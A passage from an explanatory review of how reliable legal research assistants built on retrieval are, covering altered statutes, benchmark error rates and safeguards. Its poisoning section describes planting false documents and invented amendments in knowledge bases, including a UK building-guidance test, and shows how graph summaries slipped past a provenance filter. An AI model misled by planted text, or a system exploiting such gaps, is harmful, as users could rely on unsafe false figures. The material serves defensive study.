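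Most of that gain came from swapped names and logical contradictions. For changed dates, accuracy rose only from 69% to 71%, which could be chance. That is discouraging for law, where the date a rule takes effect may decide the case. In a separate worst-case test, Chen and colleagues supplied documents that asserted popular misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Accuracy with the ordinary prompt was only 15%.

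Models may find local facts especially hard to check from memory. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine open models could tell if statements about Czech and Slovak subjects were true, altered or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, against about 33% for guessing. When asked to restate the facts in ordinary sentences, the models reproduced altered facts almost as faithfully as true ones. These were not legal questions, but a model's knowledge of a town's by-laws is probably at least as limited as its knowledge of these subjects.

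### Altered legislation

Few researchers have altered legal texts to see whether a model notices. The largest test is probably *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The models answered from memory, with the true texts, and with texts that another model had altered. Some alterations changed dates or exceptions, while others changed how the acts related to each other. The altered texts implied a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

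| Model | From memory | With true texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25%. Gemini's 14% is lower because the altered texts steered it towards wrong answers. On more than half of the questions, it was right from memory but wrong after reading the altered texts. Llama 3.1 8B made the least use of the true texts and was the least affected by the false ones. A model that can follow a statute closely may be more vulnerable when the statute is wrong. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may be more inclined to justify the text they receive.

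Altering only part of the text caused much of the loss in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B answered 88% of the questions correctly when all of the material was true and 36% when a fifth of it was altered.

These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary database errors, because the alterations were designed to mislead and the models had no retriever, which might also have returned a correct copy. The models are also no longer the newest. There seems to be no comparable test that alters the holdings of court decisions. Demir's test used substituted holdings, but it measured whether a model recognised that the true holding was missing, not whether it doubted a false statement in a judgment.

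### Training with misleading passages

The first ChatLaw paper promised a model that could overcome errors in its reference data but did not test whether it could. One way to try to build such a model is to train it on questions paired with passages that give a false answer, and reward it for giving the true one. The training also needs questions the model gets wrong from memory, paired with correct passages. Without these, the model could succeed by ignoring every passage, a problem Wu and colleagues point out in tests of this skill.

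So far the results are mixed. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied whether models could reason from a premise that contradicted what they had learned, as a legal model must when the law changes. Simple additional training taught the models shortcuts or damaged their existing knowledge. Including counterfactual material in the original training improved such reasoning but could harm performance on factual questions.

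Pham and Tran tested TCR, an existing method that trains a model to handle knowledge conflicts. On their own test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.0 points per 100 questions with TCR and 27.5 without it. On ClashEval, the model also scored about 14 points lower with TCR than without it. Pham and Tran were promoting a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Their own method leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small programs to judge its notes and choose an answer. A note that the model produces in all six attempts counts for more than one it produces once. The operator also enters an estimate of π. The program was trained on data with π₀ = 0.25, so it adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the database:

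new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose the program gives an answer from the database a 40% chance of being right, which is odds of 2 to 3. If the operator sets π at 0.95, the odds become 38 to 1, or about 97%. The system answers only when an answer's probability is above 50%, so this estimate turns a likely refusal into a confident answer. No single value of π fits a whole legal database, because national statutes are usually more reliable than scanned by-laws.

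Pham and Tran's method, which trains a system to weigh its memory against a passage, worked well on their own questions. With Qwen3.5-35B, it scored 45.3, compared with 22.6 for the model alone. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, it scored only 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the model alone. The model's memory was wrong on 60% of those questions, so consulting it did more harm than good. This suggests that the training will help only where the model already knows the law well. The result gives little evidence that a legal assistant can overcome errors in its references generally.

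### Planting false documents

Poisoning means deliberately placing false documents in a knowledge base to change a system's answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identified two conditions for it to work. The retriever has to return the planted text for the attacker's target question, and the text has to lead the model to give the attacker's answer. An attacker who can add documents doesn't need access to the model.

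In one test, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of almost 2.7 million, and the models of the time gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. The collection's size offered little protection because a retriever selects the closest matches, and the researchers had written the planted texts to match particular questions.

Whether planted texts mislead the model depends partly on how many true texts are retrieved with them. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five results for 50 ordinary questions from the same question set. For most questions, fewer than three of the five texts supported the correct answer, so five planted texts could outnumber the true ones or push them out of the results. Zhang and colleagues also report that their own attack, which plants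 only one text per question, had higher success rates than earlier methods, so the false texts do not always need to outnumber the true ones.

### The test on UK building guidance

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tests poisoning on the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting building regulations. A false answer about the width of an escape stair or the height of a roof barrier could lead to an unsafe building. The documents also suit an experiment because many of their rules are exact figures, so it is clear when an answer has changed.

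He built an assistant with LightRAG, open-source software that searches both text passages and a knowledge graph. A language model extracts the graph from the documents during indexing. The knowledge base had two official volumes, divided into 850 passages, and a DeepSeek model wrote the answers. He prepared 150 questions and registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running any attack.

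The study by He planted one, three or five false passages for each targeted question and asked the question three times. An attack counted as successful if at least two of the three answers gave the false value, omitted the correct one and were not refusals. With five planted passages, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%.

Even with only one planted passage, the system retrieved it and cited it in every answer, but just 11 to 16% of the answers met the conditions for success. The search results usually still included the true guidance, so the model had both versions. This probably explains part of why the success rate was lower than the 97% in PoisonedRAG, although the models and scoring also differed. Raising the number of planted passages from one to five increased their share of the cited references from about 22% to 42%, and the attack succeeded more often.

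The 22% also understates the harm. With five planted passages, about 60% of the answers failed the user by leaving out the correct value, often without giving the attacker's value instead.

He expected an attack on the knowledge graph to work better than one on the text, because one false relation can affect several questions. But the graph attack succeeded on only 22 of the 150 questions. In a further test without the graph, the text attack still lowered accuracy on 75 targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

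### Invented amendments

In a smaller experiment, He added three invented notices, each saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a figure. One lowered the minimum height of the barrier at a roof edge from 1,100 to 1,000 mm. The other two changed the width of an escape stair and the distance to an exit. He tested each notice three times in the main knowledge base and three times in a larger one that also contained genuine amendments. All 18 answers repeated the false figure and said that it had replaced the original rule.

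The automatic scoring missed this because it checked whether an answer included the correct value, and these answers did, while describing it as outdated. It marked ten of the 18 answers fully correct and the other eight partly correct, although a builder who relied on any of them would probably have used the false figure.

If the notices had been genuine, the answers would have been right, because a later amendment replaces an earlier rule. The model could not tell from the wording whether the government had issued the notices. A general instruction to distrust amendments would make the model unreliable whenever the law really changed.

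The tone of the answers gave users little warning. Poisoning that targeted about half of the questions reduced accuracy across all of them by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers that used strong wording such as "must" or "shall" without hedging fell by only 4.3 points.

He also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. With the clean knowledge base, 91% of the answers rated 5 were correct, compared with 62% after poisoning. The model still rated three-quarters of its answers 5 after poisoning.

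### Three defences

He tested three defences separately and in combination:

- A provenance filter compared documents with a list of approved files and their digital fingerprints. It pushed passages from unlisted documents so far down the ranking that they did not reach the model.
- A graph check removed relations that contradicted a table of official values.
- A citation check used a second model to test whether the cited text supported each sentence, and withheld the answer if it could not confirm one.

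The comparison covered the graph attack but not the more successful text attack. Of the 150 questions, 72 were targets. In the table, a refusal counts as an incorrect answer.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
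| Citation check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Provenance filter and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The last combination in He's study had the lowest attack success rate, but that rate alone is misleading because the system had stopped answering most questions, including harmless ones. Every combination with the citation check refused between 69% and 80% of the targeted questions. In the main test, the check withheld answers because it could not confirm them, and it never identified a contradiction.

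This result is weak evidence against citation checks in general, because LightRAG's references named whole files and the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A system that cites the exact paragraph might do much better. The graph check was limited because its table of official values covered only about half of the questions, and because the planted texts made false claims about when a rule applied instead of stating a different number.

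The provenance filter was clearly the most useful defence, and it caused no measurable loss of accuracy in a separate test on a clean knowledge base. However, that result only narrowly met He's standard for ruling out a loss of more than five points, and a variant with a different graph search lost 32 points. The filter worked because the planted documents were not on the approved list. It never judged whether a document was true, so it could not have caught an error in an official file.

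### The route around the filter

The filter controlled which passages reached the model, but LightRAG also gives the model short descriptions from its knowledge graph. LightRAG writes these descriptions when it indexes the documents, and may combine several sources in one description. The descriptions do not record which document each claim came from, and none of He's defences checked them.

If someone plants a document with a false stair width, LightRAG copies the claim into its graph description of escape stairs during indexing. The filter later blocks the document's passages, but the description still reaches the model. For two questions on which the attack had succeeded despite the filter, the model's full input contained the false claim in the graph descriptions every time and never in the passages.

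He confirmed the gap with 20 questions that depended on a genuine amendment. The assistant answered three correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was on the approved list, and 17 when it was in the index but not on the list. The filter should have blocked the unlisted amendment, but its wording reached the model through the graph. This improved accuracy because the amendment was genuine, but a false one could reach the model the same way. He therefore recommends checking documents before indexing them.

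He also tried attacks designed to evade each defence, and none did better than the original attack. But the filter had already removed all the planted passages, and the attacks did not adapt after failing, so this is weak evidence of how well the defences would work against a persistent attacker.

The study covers one system, one language model and a small, carefully chosen knowledge base. Its author wrote the questions and the scoring rules, and did not run the main attacks on the larger collections. The exact rates may therefore not apply to a commercial legal assistant, but the gap in the filter is a concern for any system that stores summaries without recording their sources.

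### Who could add false law?

The researchers poisoned their own copies of databases, so their results show what someone with permission to add documents could do, not how often such attacks happen. Zou and colleagues suggest that attackers could edit Wikipedia, publish misleading websites or work inside the organisation that owns the database.

Outsiders would find it hard to poison a collection that a publisher copies directly from official sources, because they would need access to the government's website, the publisher's systems or an employee's account. An assistant that searches the open web is much easier to attack, because anyone can publish a page that looks like legal guidance. The 2024 version of ChatLaw searches the internet as well as legal databases, so its safety depends partly on which websites it accepts.

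A law firm's own collection may be vulnerable in other ways, because it can include old memos, clients' files and documents from the opposing side in a lawsuit, some written by people with an interest in the answer. Court filings pose a similar risk because each side writes its brief to favour its client. If an assistant retrieves a brief and treats its argument as settled law, the user gets a misleading answer even though nobody intended to poison the database.

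An attacker also has to predict what people will ask. That is difficult for a dispute with unusual facts, but much easier for a filing deadline, a tax rate or the width of an escape stair. A false figure planted in the database could stay there for months before anyone compared it with the official text.

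## How often do legal assistants with a database answer wrongly?

Published error rates for legal assistants vary widely, from under 5% of answers in some tests to nearly half in others. Much of that spread is because the studies used different products, questions and definitions of an error.

The best-known figures date from the spring of 2024, when Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial products and found that two hallucinated on about 17% of questions and the third on 33%. In October 2026, Demir still gave 17 to 33% as the rate for commercial legal research tools, although LexisNexis had released a new generation of its product by June 2024.

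### What counted as an error in 2024

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Magesh and colleagues registered the questions before running the test, so they could not pick the ones the products got wrong. They scored the answers by hand. Another reader, using only their written rules, rescored 48 answers and reached the same verdict on 85%.

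An answer counted as a hallucination if it included a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, and so did correct answers without citations.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
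| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column divides the number of hallucinated answers by the number of accurate and hallucinated answers combined. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is that low because it gave no usable answer to most questions. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. But when only direct answers are counted, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

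Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false statement made an answer count as a hallucination, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

The choice of products caused a dispute because the first release of the results covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool, which Thomson Reuters had refused three requests to access. Ask Practical Law AI was a poor substitute because it searches only the company's practice guides. Thomson Reuters granted access after the release, and the team ran the same questions there in late May 2024. Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

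The vendors also used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in that the links led to real documents. By that standard, the answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten had no hallucinated citation.

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, partly to test the vendors' claims, so their percentages do not estimate how often a lawyer would see an error in ordinary use. The version of their paper published in 2025 has the same headline rates.

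### Where the errors began

The three products showed users which documents they had retrieved, but not which parts of those documents the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents with the answers to work out the probable causes of errors. An error could have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
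|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misreading or faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepting the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI gave only about 34 hallucinated answers, so its percentages are rough. They still suggest that it had more trouble finding suitable sources, while Westlaw's tool had more trouble reading them.

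Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, using a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept. Westlaw cited a passage as evidence that a court had recognised users' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage only described what the game's owner had announced.

Sometimes the cited document showed that the answer was out of date. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down. The answer drew on the part of the judgment that described the law, so a user who read only that part would not have noticed the error.

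Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing its statements and left out any case with a red warning flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, a safeguard against bad precedents left the overruled rule in the answer and removed the citation that would have alerted the user.

These causes correspond only loosely to the four places where an answer can go wrong. "Poor search results", for example, could mean that the retriever missed a document or that the database lacked it. Magesh and colleagues generally blamed the search because they considered the Lexis and Westlaw collections large enough to cover all their questions, but they could not inspect either database.

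### Fifty states at once

Both companies also sell tools that compare the law of all fifty states on one question. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested these tools on unemployment insurance, which each state runs under its own rules. The researchers are at Stanford, and one of them, Daniel Ho, also worked on the 2024 study.

They used LaborBench, a test that Hariri and Ho had built from comparison tables published by the US Department of Labor. Federal attorneys spend more than six months a year compiling these tables. The test has 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits.

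The table gives three measures besides accuracy. Precision, *P*, is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right. Recall, *R*, is the share of the true "yes" answers that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Best standard RAG system from earlier work | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
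| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, after correction | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI had similar accuracy but made opposite mistakes. The Labor Department listed 38 states with an alternative way to calculate whether a worker had earned enough to qualify. Westlaw AI reported 49 states and Lexis+ AI reported 19.

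Westlaw AI's wrong "yes" answers were often based on related laws. On the food-stamp question, it treated provisions about child support deductions as permission to recover food stamps. A lawyer who reads the cited provision can catch that mistake. Provisions that Lexis+ AI missed are harder to catch because a wrong "no" gives the lawyer no provision to check.

Westlaw AI's character limit may explain some of its errors. It accepted only 300 characters per question, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation that accompanied each one. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, enough for the full text.

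Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states it searched. When Afane and colleagues asked 24 of the questions about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The underlying statutes were presumably the same both times, so missing law probably doesn't explain the changes.

### How STARA reads a code

STARA, short for Statutory Research Assistant, is a system from the same Stanford group. Where an ordinary retriever passes on a handful of passages, STARA has the model examine far more of the law:

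1. Software divides a state's code into provisions and records where each one sits among the titles, chapters and sections.
2. It adds the context that a provision needs, including definitions, the sections it refers to and the text above it in the hierarchy.
3. An optional keyword filter removes provisions that seem to be about other subjects.
4. A language model reads each remaining provision and decides whether it is relevant.
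5. The system answers "yes" or "no", with its reasons and citations to the statute.

STARA's thoroughness made it slow. It needed about 20 minutes per state for a batch of five questions, and days for the whole test, whereas the commercial products advertise surveys "in minutes".

Because the researchers controlled the texts and could check the citations, they could trace errors to each of the four faults:

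- **Missing law:** STARA searched only statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put their rules on looking for part-time work in regulations or policy documents.
- **Law not found:** The keyword filter sometimes removed a relevant provision because its wording was unusual. Two question types accounted for 24 of the 69 misses that Afane and colleagues counted.
- **Outdated text:** Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000. STARA reported it as a method the state uses.
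- **Misreading:** Another Michigan provision lets the state share information with the federal department that runs food stamps. STARA took it as permission to deduct food-stamp debts.

The outdated Michigan formula also shows a gap in the test, because the question did not specify whether an expired rule still in the code should count as a "yes". Many of the 44 answers that the researchers classed as reasoning errors involved such rules.

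### Errors in the answer key

STARA initially had 181 false positives, answers of "yes" where the Labor Department's tables had "no". Afane and colleagues checked every one against the statutes. In 135 cases, STARA had found a real provision that the department's attorneys had missed.

For example, West Virginia lets its commissioner deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, but the tables did not list this power. For California, the tables listed only financial hardship as a reason to waive repayment of excess benefits. The statute also allows a waiver when recovery would be unfair to someone who was not at fault, which would matter to people deciding whether to appeal a demand for repayment.

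The attorneys had to search fifty codes that use different words for the same idea and sometimes place a rule in a definition or a cross-reference. Their tables had the same weaknesses as a legal database, and the number of omissions varied by state. Michigan had nine omissions among its 31 questions, while STARA found none for Arizona or Kentucky.

The 135 omissions make up about 8% of the answer key. A perfect system would therefore have scored only about 92% on the original test, because finding law that the experts missed would have counted as an error. A system that copied the Labor Department's tables would have scored 100%.

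Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial products' scores. Westlaw AI had 596 apparent false positives, too many to check by hand. In a sample of three question types, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were actually correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 7 of 9 for STARA.

A corrected answer key would not necessarily raise the commercial products' scores too. Lexis+ AI had 97 apparent false positives. If three-eighths of them were real provisions, about 36 of its errors would become correct answers. But if those 36 were among the 135 provisions that STARA found missing from the key, Lexis+ AI would have missed the other 99, and its answers on those would change from correct to wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 64% to about 60%.

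The corrected 92% may be too high. The researchers did not systematically recheck questions that both STARA and the Labor Department answered "no", so any provision that both missed remains uncounted. Some corrections also required judgment, such as counting a Minnesota training programme for entrepreneurs as equivalent to a self-employment programme. The researchers were evaluating their own group's system, so an independent review of these decisions would be useful.

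Some of the paper's figures also disagree. Standard RAG's accuracy is 70% in the abstract but 66% in the results table. The always-"yes" program's F1 is 73% in the text but 67% in the table. The text reports 69 missed provisions for STARA, but STARA's precision, recall and false positives imply about 86.

A larger discrepancy affects the comparison with Westlaw AI. The always-"yes" row implies that half of the correct answers were "yes", but the results for Westlaw AI and STARA both imply about 40%. Afane and colleagues report that Westlaw AI had a lower F1 than the always-"yes" program. If the true share was 40%, that program's F1 would be 57%, below Westlaw AI's 64%, but a program that always answered "no" would be right 60% of the time, slightly more often than Westlaw AI. None of these discrepancies is large enough to change STARA's lead.

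Answer keys can go out of date as well. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research products, asked how many states required hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, from March 2025, listed three states but included a note that Colorado's law would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the answers that July, when the law had ended and ChatGPT's answer of two states was correct.

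In a similar case from the 2024 study, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. This was wrong that spring because the federal appeals court there had struck down the ban. The same answer would have been right a few weeks later, after the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024.

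### One wrong claim in a long answer

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a study from the University of Luxembourg, examined the content of the systems' answers. It used ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of 317 questions with expert-checked answers. Of these questions, 149 concern the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 concern Luxembourg's Civil Code, in French.

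The study covers eight experimental systems, which pair each of two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding model E5, with each of four language models. Software split each answer into factual claims and checked whether reference material supported them. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one claim was unsupported or contradicted.

| Retriever and model | GDPR | Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
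| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% |

The better retriever depended on the model. Switching from BM25 to E5 greatly reduced Mixtral's errors on the Civil Code but more than doubled GPT-5's.

Most of the hallucinated answers had only one bad claim. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 18 claims in an average GDPR answer, and only 1.5% of its claims were bad. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad claim in an answer with *n* claims would be

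1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of bad claims. With *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 18, the result is about 24%, close to the observed 20.1%. Mixtral with E5 had three times the share of bad claims, 4.7%, but made only six claims per answer, so its answer-level rate was almost the same. A low error rate per statement can still leave a user with many flawed answers, and the length of Westlaw's answers probably had a similar effect in 2024.

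Das and colleagues also report a "strict" rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the broad rate, which counts those claims too. Yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the Civil Code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the broad rate is 8.3%. The two rates probably come from different labelling methods, so we can't learn much about how serious the errors were by comparing them.

To check their findings, Das and colleagues ran six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. They describe the trends as similar, and Llama 3.1 8B was again among the worst, but the best system changed. The rate for GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 8.3% on the original Civil Code questions to 33.8% on the new ones. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rates on the new questions for both laws, at 4.2% and 8.5%.

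### Questions that assume something false

People who ask legal questions often have a mistaken idea of the law. ClaimRAG-LAW includes a question about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to correct the user. Many systems accepted the premise and explained how the supposed requirement worked.

The original test had only 13 false-premise questions, too few for reliable rates. The expert's set had more, including 26 on the GDPR. The share of hallucinated answers to those 26 ranged from 12% for GPT-4 with E5 to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B with BM25. All six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general questions about the GDPR, and four of the six did so on the Civil Code.

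Magesh and colleagues had found the opposite with commercial products, which were most accurate on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, for example, detected that a question about a filing deadline relied on a provision that Congress had since amended. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because for these questions alone, Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the product had found no relevant sources.

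A false premise, like a database error, gives the model a wrong starting point, but the Luxembourg study did not test database errors. Das and colleagues treated its legal texts, the GDPR and an official consolidation of the Civil Code, as correct, and the question writers worked from the same texts. If the consolidation contained an outdated article, the answer and the answer key could both repeat it, and the test would record no error. The study's error rates therefore measure how often systems answer wrongly when their legal texts are sound.

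*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a broader definition of hallucination, based on whether the cited authority is still valid and supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. An accurate quotation from a repealed statute could then be a hallucination. Scoring answers this way would require someone to check the law outside the database.

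### Tests of newer products

The October 2025 report from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, covers newer products than the 2024 study. Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three legal assistants, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 research questions from large US law firms. Practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Vals AI discarded one question because of a wording error.

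Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, counting only the questions each product responded to, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%.

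Each answer received up to three points, and a correct conclusion with minor mistakes earned two, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. A product could score 80% by answering four-fifths of the questions perfectly and earning no points on the rest, or by answering two-fifths perfectly and making only minor mistakes on the others. The second product would almost never mislead anyone about the main conclusion.

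The lawyers' lower score should also be interpreted with care. Their shorter answers often left out details in the reference answer, but the lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

Vals AI recorded two responses in which Alexi reported that it could not find the documents it needed, and eight each for Midpage and ChatGPT. Together, these were about 2% of all responses from the four products. In some of these cases, ChatGPT then answered from its training data. The counts leave out every case in which a product lacked the right document but did not report it.

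The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. ChatGPT scored higher only in the category of questions that needed the latest information. It searched the open web by default, while the legal products often searched only their own databases. Restricting a product to a trusted collection can therefore improve its citations but also make it miss recent changes.

The test was easier than ordinary research in one respect, because each question named the jurisdiction to search. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved several jurisdictions, though there were only 14 such questions.

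Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent from the report. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so products whose vendors expect them to do badly may be missing. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

Vals AI's 2026 tests mostly compare language models. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a language model of that name, describes the company's Legal Research Bench, which has 413 questions and gives every model the same tools, including web search and CourtListener. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement, which is a much stricter standard than in the 2025 report. In Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which has 262 questions about US immigration law, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in October 2026 with 75.4%. These tests give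 a better idea of current models, but they do not measure what a commercial legal database adds or leaves out.

Thomson Reuters has tested its own newer systems. One test (Thomson Reuters, 2026) used 53 questions from the company's experts to compare models that could search Westlaw and Practical Law with models that searched the web. The company reports that access to its content made answers more complete and better supported. A language model scored the answers and judged factual support by checking claims against the sources they cited, so a claim that repeated an error in a Westlaw document could pass. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a review by experienced attorneys of the company's CoCounsel Legal assistant on 50 complex tasks.

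Outsiders can test a database product when its operator cooperates. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes independent tests that checked LawNet AI, the Singapore Academy of Law's assistant, for incorrect, unsupported and incomplete answers. There seems to be no comparable independent test of the main Westlaw and Lexis research assistants as they stood in late 2026.

### What the tests can reveal about the database

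A wrong answer from a commercial product seldom shows which fault caused it. Afane and colleagues could not tell whether Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI lacked certain statutes or failed to find them, because neither company discloses exactly what its tool searches. In experiments such as Legal RAG Bench and the Munich date tests, researchers can isolate a single fault because they choose the texts.

| Study | What it can show about the database | What it cannot show |
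|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, three commercial products | Products with large collections still gave outdated law, and poor search results contributed to many errors. | Whether a needed document was missing or the search overlooked it, and whether any stored text was false |
| Afane and colleagues, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI | Their surveys of state law often missed provisions or reported ones that did not apply. | Whether gaps in the collection or failures of the search caused the errors |
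| Afane and colleagues, STARA | Missing regulations and expired provisions caused some errors, and an expert compilation had at least 135 omissions. | Provisions that both STARA and the Labor Department missed |
| Das and colleagues, eight experimental systems | Systems made unsupported claims even with reliable texts. | The effect of missing, outdated or false texts |
| Vals AI, report of October 2025 | Products reported that they could not find the right documents for about 2% of responses. | Gaps that the products did not notice, and anything about Westlaw or Lexis |
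| Thomson Reuters, test of July 2026 | Access to Westlaw and Practical Law improved answers compared with web search, by the company's own scoring. | Whether the documents in those collections were correct |

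## Which safeguards work, and against which failure?

A safeguard can act on the database, the search or the finished answer. The best-known ones check the finished answer to confirm that a cited case exists, that a quotation matches its source, and that the source supports the claim. These checks compare the answer with a text, so they can't show that the text itself is out of date or false. To catch those errors, the operator has to record in the database where each text came from and when it applied.

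### What enters the database

An operator can copy statutes and judgments directly from the bodies that issue them, and log each document before indexing it. A useful entry gives the source, the edition, the time of copying and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The operator can use this log to filter out unapproved files, the defence that worked best in He's poisoning experiment. The log also helps with honest mistakes. If a court withdraws a ruling, the operator can find and delete every passage and summary that came from it. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the copy hasn't changed since the operator admitted it.

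Someone also has to decide which sources to admit. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for a system that would help judges with medical lawsuits. The system would admit only material that the relevant experts have critically examined, and both parties would have equal access to it. It would also need medical knowledge from two dates in the same case. Judges assess whether a doctor was negligent using what was known at the time of the treatment, but assess whether the treatment caused the injury using the latest knowledge when the hearings close. Deleting old textbooks would therefore make it impossible to assess negligence. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well the rules would work.

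There is some evidence that a small vetted collection can match the open web. In *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024) had law professors and students answer questions from a Reddit legal advice forum according to Canadian law. GPT-3.5 then answered 323 of the questions, each using one document, either from a Google search or from a set of 850 that the experts had cited for other questions. Its answers contradicted the experts' answers about equally often with either source.

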